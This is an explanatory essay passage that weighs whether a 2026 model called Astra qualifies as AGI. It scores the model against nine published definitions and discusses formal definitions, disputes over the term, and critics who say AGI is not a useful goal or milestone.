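Later claims have mostly been about superintelligence. On November 20, an Anthropic researcher announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Two days later, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived, but he named no model and gave no evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself under all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence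 Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports. On December 1, Altman said OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. He apparently didn't call them AGI in the remarks that Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) covers.

### Astra under nine definitions

In the table, "met" means that published evidence reaches the threshold, "not met" means that it falls short, and "not tested" means that no published evidence decides the matter.

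| Definition | Threshold | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Can attempt an open-ended range of tasks | Works on mathematics, code, legal documents and unfamiliar games | Met |
| Chen and colleagues | Flexible, general competence, without perfection | They judged that earlier models already had it | Met |
| Legg and Hutter | None, only a score that nobody can compute | None | Not tested |
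| ARC Prize | Acquires any skill a person can, as efficiently | 62.7% on grid games with one harness, 99.9% with another | Not met with the first harness; not tested beyond games with the second |
| Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI" | Median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks | No agreed list of tasks | Not tested |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100 points for ten mental abilities | GPT-5 scored 57; the official list had no 2026 models in August | Not tested |
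| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | 41.4% on AutomationBench, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam | Not tested |
| Marcus and Brundage | At least eight of ten difficult tasks | Marcus estimates one or two | Not met |
| Deutsch | Creates explanations and chooses its own problems | No trial of which problems it would choose | Not tested |

The two definitions that Astra meets depend most on the judge's opinion. No score marks the point at which competence becomes flexible and general, so a sceptic could apply Chen and colleagues' standard and reach the opposite verdict. The "not met" verdict for Marcus and Brundage's test is also provisional, because it rests on an estimate by one of the people who wrote the test, a prominent critic of language models.

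Astra gets two verdicts under ARC Prize's definition because the definition applies to a system, and Astra is a different system with each harness. People learned some of the games more efficiently than Astra with the basic harness, and one such skill is enough for it to fail. With the other harness, Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level than people on average, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. That system would fail only if people learned something else more efficiently. Driving, LeCun's example, is a plausible candidate, but somebody would have to try to teach Astra to drive to find out.

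The scores in the charter row measure how well Astra does office procedures and complicated professional tasks. Astra scored 41.4% on a test of office procedures, but without knowing how office workers would have done on the same tasks, we can't tell whether it outperforms them, as the charter requires. The scores are evidence that Astra doesn't meet the standard Brockman described in the spring, because an AI that could do almost any intellectual task on a computer should presumably score higher than 41.4%. In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, a Chinese article on what it would take for AGI to arrive, 吴 (2026) observes that Astra excels when the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but often fails in long processes with vague goals.

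The AGI Society compared Astra with a much longer list of tests on September 10, a week after the launch. The comparison was incomplete because nobody had tested Astra on some of the abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence, and most of the available scores came from OpenAI itself. For the imitation game, the Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models, which suggests that OpenAI could build a system that passes. Astra might still do worse than an older model if, for example, OpenAI had trained it to admit to being an AI.

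The Society also relies on earlier models for the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to produce something its designers can't explain by its design. This test may be too easy for any neural network. Nobody writes the weights by hand, so designers often can't explain even a network's ordinary outputs.

### One claim under five kinds of definition

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones kept the claim fixed and changed the definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim was that current generative AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones sorted definitions into five families by what each counts as an achievement, and reached these verdicts:

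- **Task performance:** the claim passes.
- **Economic substitution:** undecided, because there was no suitable evidence of AI replacing human labour.
- **Levels of capability**, such as those of Morris and colleagues: the claim fails.
- **Mental abilities**, as in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition: the claim fails.
- **Efficient learning**, as in Chollet's definition: the claim fails.

A sixth position, that AGI isn't the sort of thing that either has or hasn't arrived, refuses to give a verdict.

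The claim passes under the first family partly because of its wording. Suppose a system beats a well-educated adult at 60 tasks out of 100 but can't remember what anyone said yesterday. It outperforms her on many tasks, so it is an AGI by that standard, but Hendrycks and colleagues would give it zero for storing long-term memories. Aguilera Briones makes a similar point. The phrase "well-educated adult" sounds demanding because it comes from a definition that requires the adult's full range of abilities, but "many cognitive tasks" doesn't include that requirement.

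The exercise shows how verdicts can differ, but it is weak evidence that these verdicts are right. One person chose the definitions, grouped them, scored them and wrote the claim. Nobody has checked whether a second scorer would agree, and Aguilera Briones says that independent scoring and outside cases are still necessary. Grouping the definitions differently might also change the count. The evidence predates Astra, so anyone repeating the exercise now would have to reconsider the verdict on efficient learning.

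Aguilera Briones adds useful questions to ask about every definition: who wrote it, who profits from a particular verdict, who decides whether a system qualifies, whether outsiders can check, and who may change the threshold. Forrester does well on one point, since it fixed its definition more than a year before Astra came out. But it also decided for itself that Astra qualifies, and it offers clients a report and advice about what to do next.

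### Disputes about facts and disputes about words

To test whether people disagree only about a word, the philosopher David Chalmers suggests that they stop using it and see whether they still disagree. For AGI, we can ask whether the two sides would still predict different behaviour.

Marcus and Huang might not disagree about what Astra can do. In March, Huang said that an agent could make a billion-dollar app but that 100,000 agents couldn't build Nvidia. Marcus could accept both statements and still expect Astra to fail most of his ten tasks, and Huang hasn't said that it would pass them. LeCun and Musk don't obviously disagree about self-driving cars either. LeCun argues that a system with such gaps shouldn't be called "superintelligence".

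Walsh predicted that Astra would fail at things an eight-year-old can do, and Brockman may agree. In the spring, Brockman said that AI still struggled with some very basic tasks that people can do. If he believes the same of Astra, the two men expect the same behaviour from it but disagree about whether to call it AGI. To find out, researchers could list a hundred things that most eight-year-olds can do at a computer, ask both men how many Astra will fail, and then test it. Limiting the list to computer tasks excludes things like tying shoelaces, which a program without a body automatically fails.

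Marcus and Agüera y Arcas seem to disagree about facts. Marcus says language models often make mistakes on tasks unlike their training data, while Agüera y Arcas says the range of tasks a user can give them is open-ended. If Marcus expected a new model to do 20% of some unfamiliar tasks correctly and Agüera y Arcas expected 80%, a test could show who was closer, and neither would need the word AGI. Goertzel's remark about a creative spark would also be testable if he named something Astra would fail to create.

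Comparing predictions about behaviour would miss some factual disputes. Two people could predict the same replies from Block's lookup table and still disagree about how it produces them. They could settle this by looking inside the machine.

Other disputes are about values. Johnson asks why economic value should define general intelligence when it leaves out things such as care and ethical judgment, a question no test of Astra could answer. Aguilera Briones compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as democracy, which people use to praise as well as to describe. People who agreed on everything a system could do might still argue over how to define such a word, because whoever defines it influences what investors fund and what governments regulate.

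### One definition, several measures, or no term at all

If everyone adopted one definition, they could at least argue about the same thing. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a claim about AGI is undefined, rather than false, until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, how to measure success and what resources the system may use. The basic formula is

G = E[Π(τ, A; B)].

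- A is the system, and τ (tau) is a task drawn at random from a chosen mix.
- B is the budget, which limits computing power, memory, time, training examples and use of tools.
- Π (pi) is how well the system does the task within that budget.
- E means that we take the average over the mix of tasks, which gives the system's generality, G.

Suppose the threshold is 90%, and a system does every office task correctly except those that involve handwritten forms. It scores 92% and qualifies in an office where such forms make up 8% of the tasks, but scores 88% and doesn't qualify in one where they make up 12%.

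Majumdar claims to prove that even an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer qualify as an AGI. If the score is a simple average, this can happen only to a system very close to the threshold, because replacing 1% of the tasks changes the score by at most one percentage point. Majumdar's full definition adds other conditions, including robustness, that a system may more easily fail to meet after such a change.

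Majumdar also argues that no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly in every case. The argument resembles Rice's theorem. Under that theorem, no program can always tell whether any given program's behaviour has some particular property. Proofs about individual programs are still possible. Programmers can prove that a particular program sorts lists correctly, for example, even though no program can identify every program that does. But for a system as complicated as Astra, we would have to rely on samples of its behaviour, as we do with people.

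Majumdar is right that any exact definition needs these choices. Two parties to a contract can agree on them, but wider agreement is unlikely because economists and psychologists want to know different things.

Reporting several measures separately avoids having to reconcile them. Someone could publish Astra's efficiency at unfamiliar games, its scores for each mental ability and its success at paid work, specifying the harness for each, and let readers decide what matters to them. But a company can then advertise whichever number looks best, as happened with Astra's 99.9%. Regulators and contracts also need a definite yes or no, though they could require a system to pass several thresholds at once.

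OpenAI has proposed thresholds that don't mention AGI. In an essay of November 30, 2026, it suggested basing them on perplexity together with other evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity is easier to measure than intelligence, but it depends on which text the testers choose, and a model that predicts text well may still be unable to run a project.

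Some critics want researchers to stop aiming for AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the goal creates an illusion of consensus, makes choices about values look purely technical, and lets researchers put off hard questions in the hope that a general system will answer them. They recommend more specific and more varied goals, and want more people to have a say in choosing them. Doctors and patients can discuss a goal like "detect this cancer earlier", and researchers can tell if they have failed to meet it. The objection is that some researchers are interested in generality itself. Someone who wants to know how a single system can learn both chess and chemistry can't replace that question with one about cancer.

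Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) make a different criticism in *AGI is not a milestone*. They argue that crossing a capability threshold will not produce sudden effects, because businesses take years or decades to adopt a technology. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapons, whose arrival was obvious. A company's announcement that it has built AGI is therefore no guide to how businesses should plan or governments should respond.

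The reaction to Astra supports them so far. The stock market didn't react to Huang's declaration, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution, arguing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. People can assess that argument without deciding whether Astra is AGI. But a gradual change can be enormous. Electricity spread over decades, and it would have been a mistake to ignore it because nobody could name the day it arrived.

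Irving, who defends the term, replies that a place can be real even if its borders are vague. Nobody can say exactly where the Alps begin, but a driver in Rome can plan a route there, and anyone on top of Mont Blanc knows they have arrived. Similarly, researchers could work towards AGI without an exact threshold, and some future system might qualify under every serious definition.

This is a good answer to the complaint that "AGI" is vague, but the term is also ambiguous, just as "Georgia" can mean a country or an American state. A laboratory that pursues efficient learning and one that pursues profitable work may both say they are building AGI. Speakers can remove the ambiguity by saying which definition they mean.
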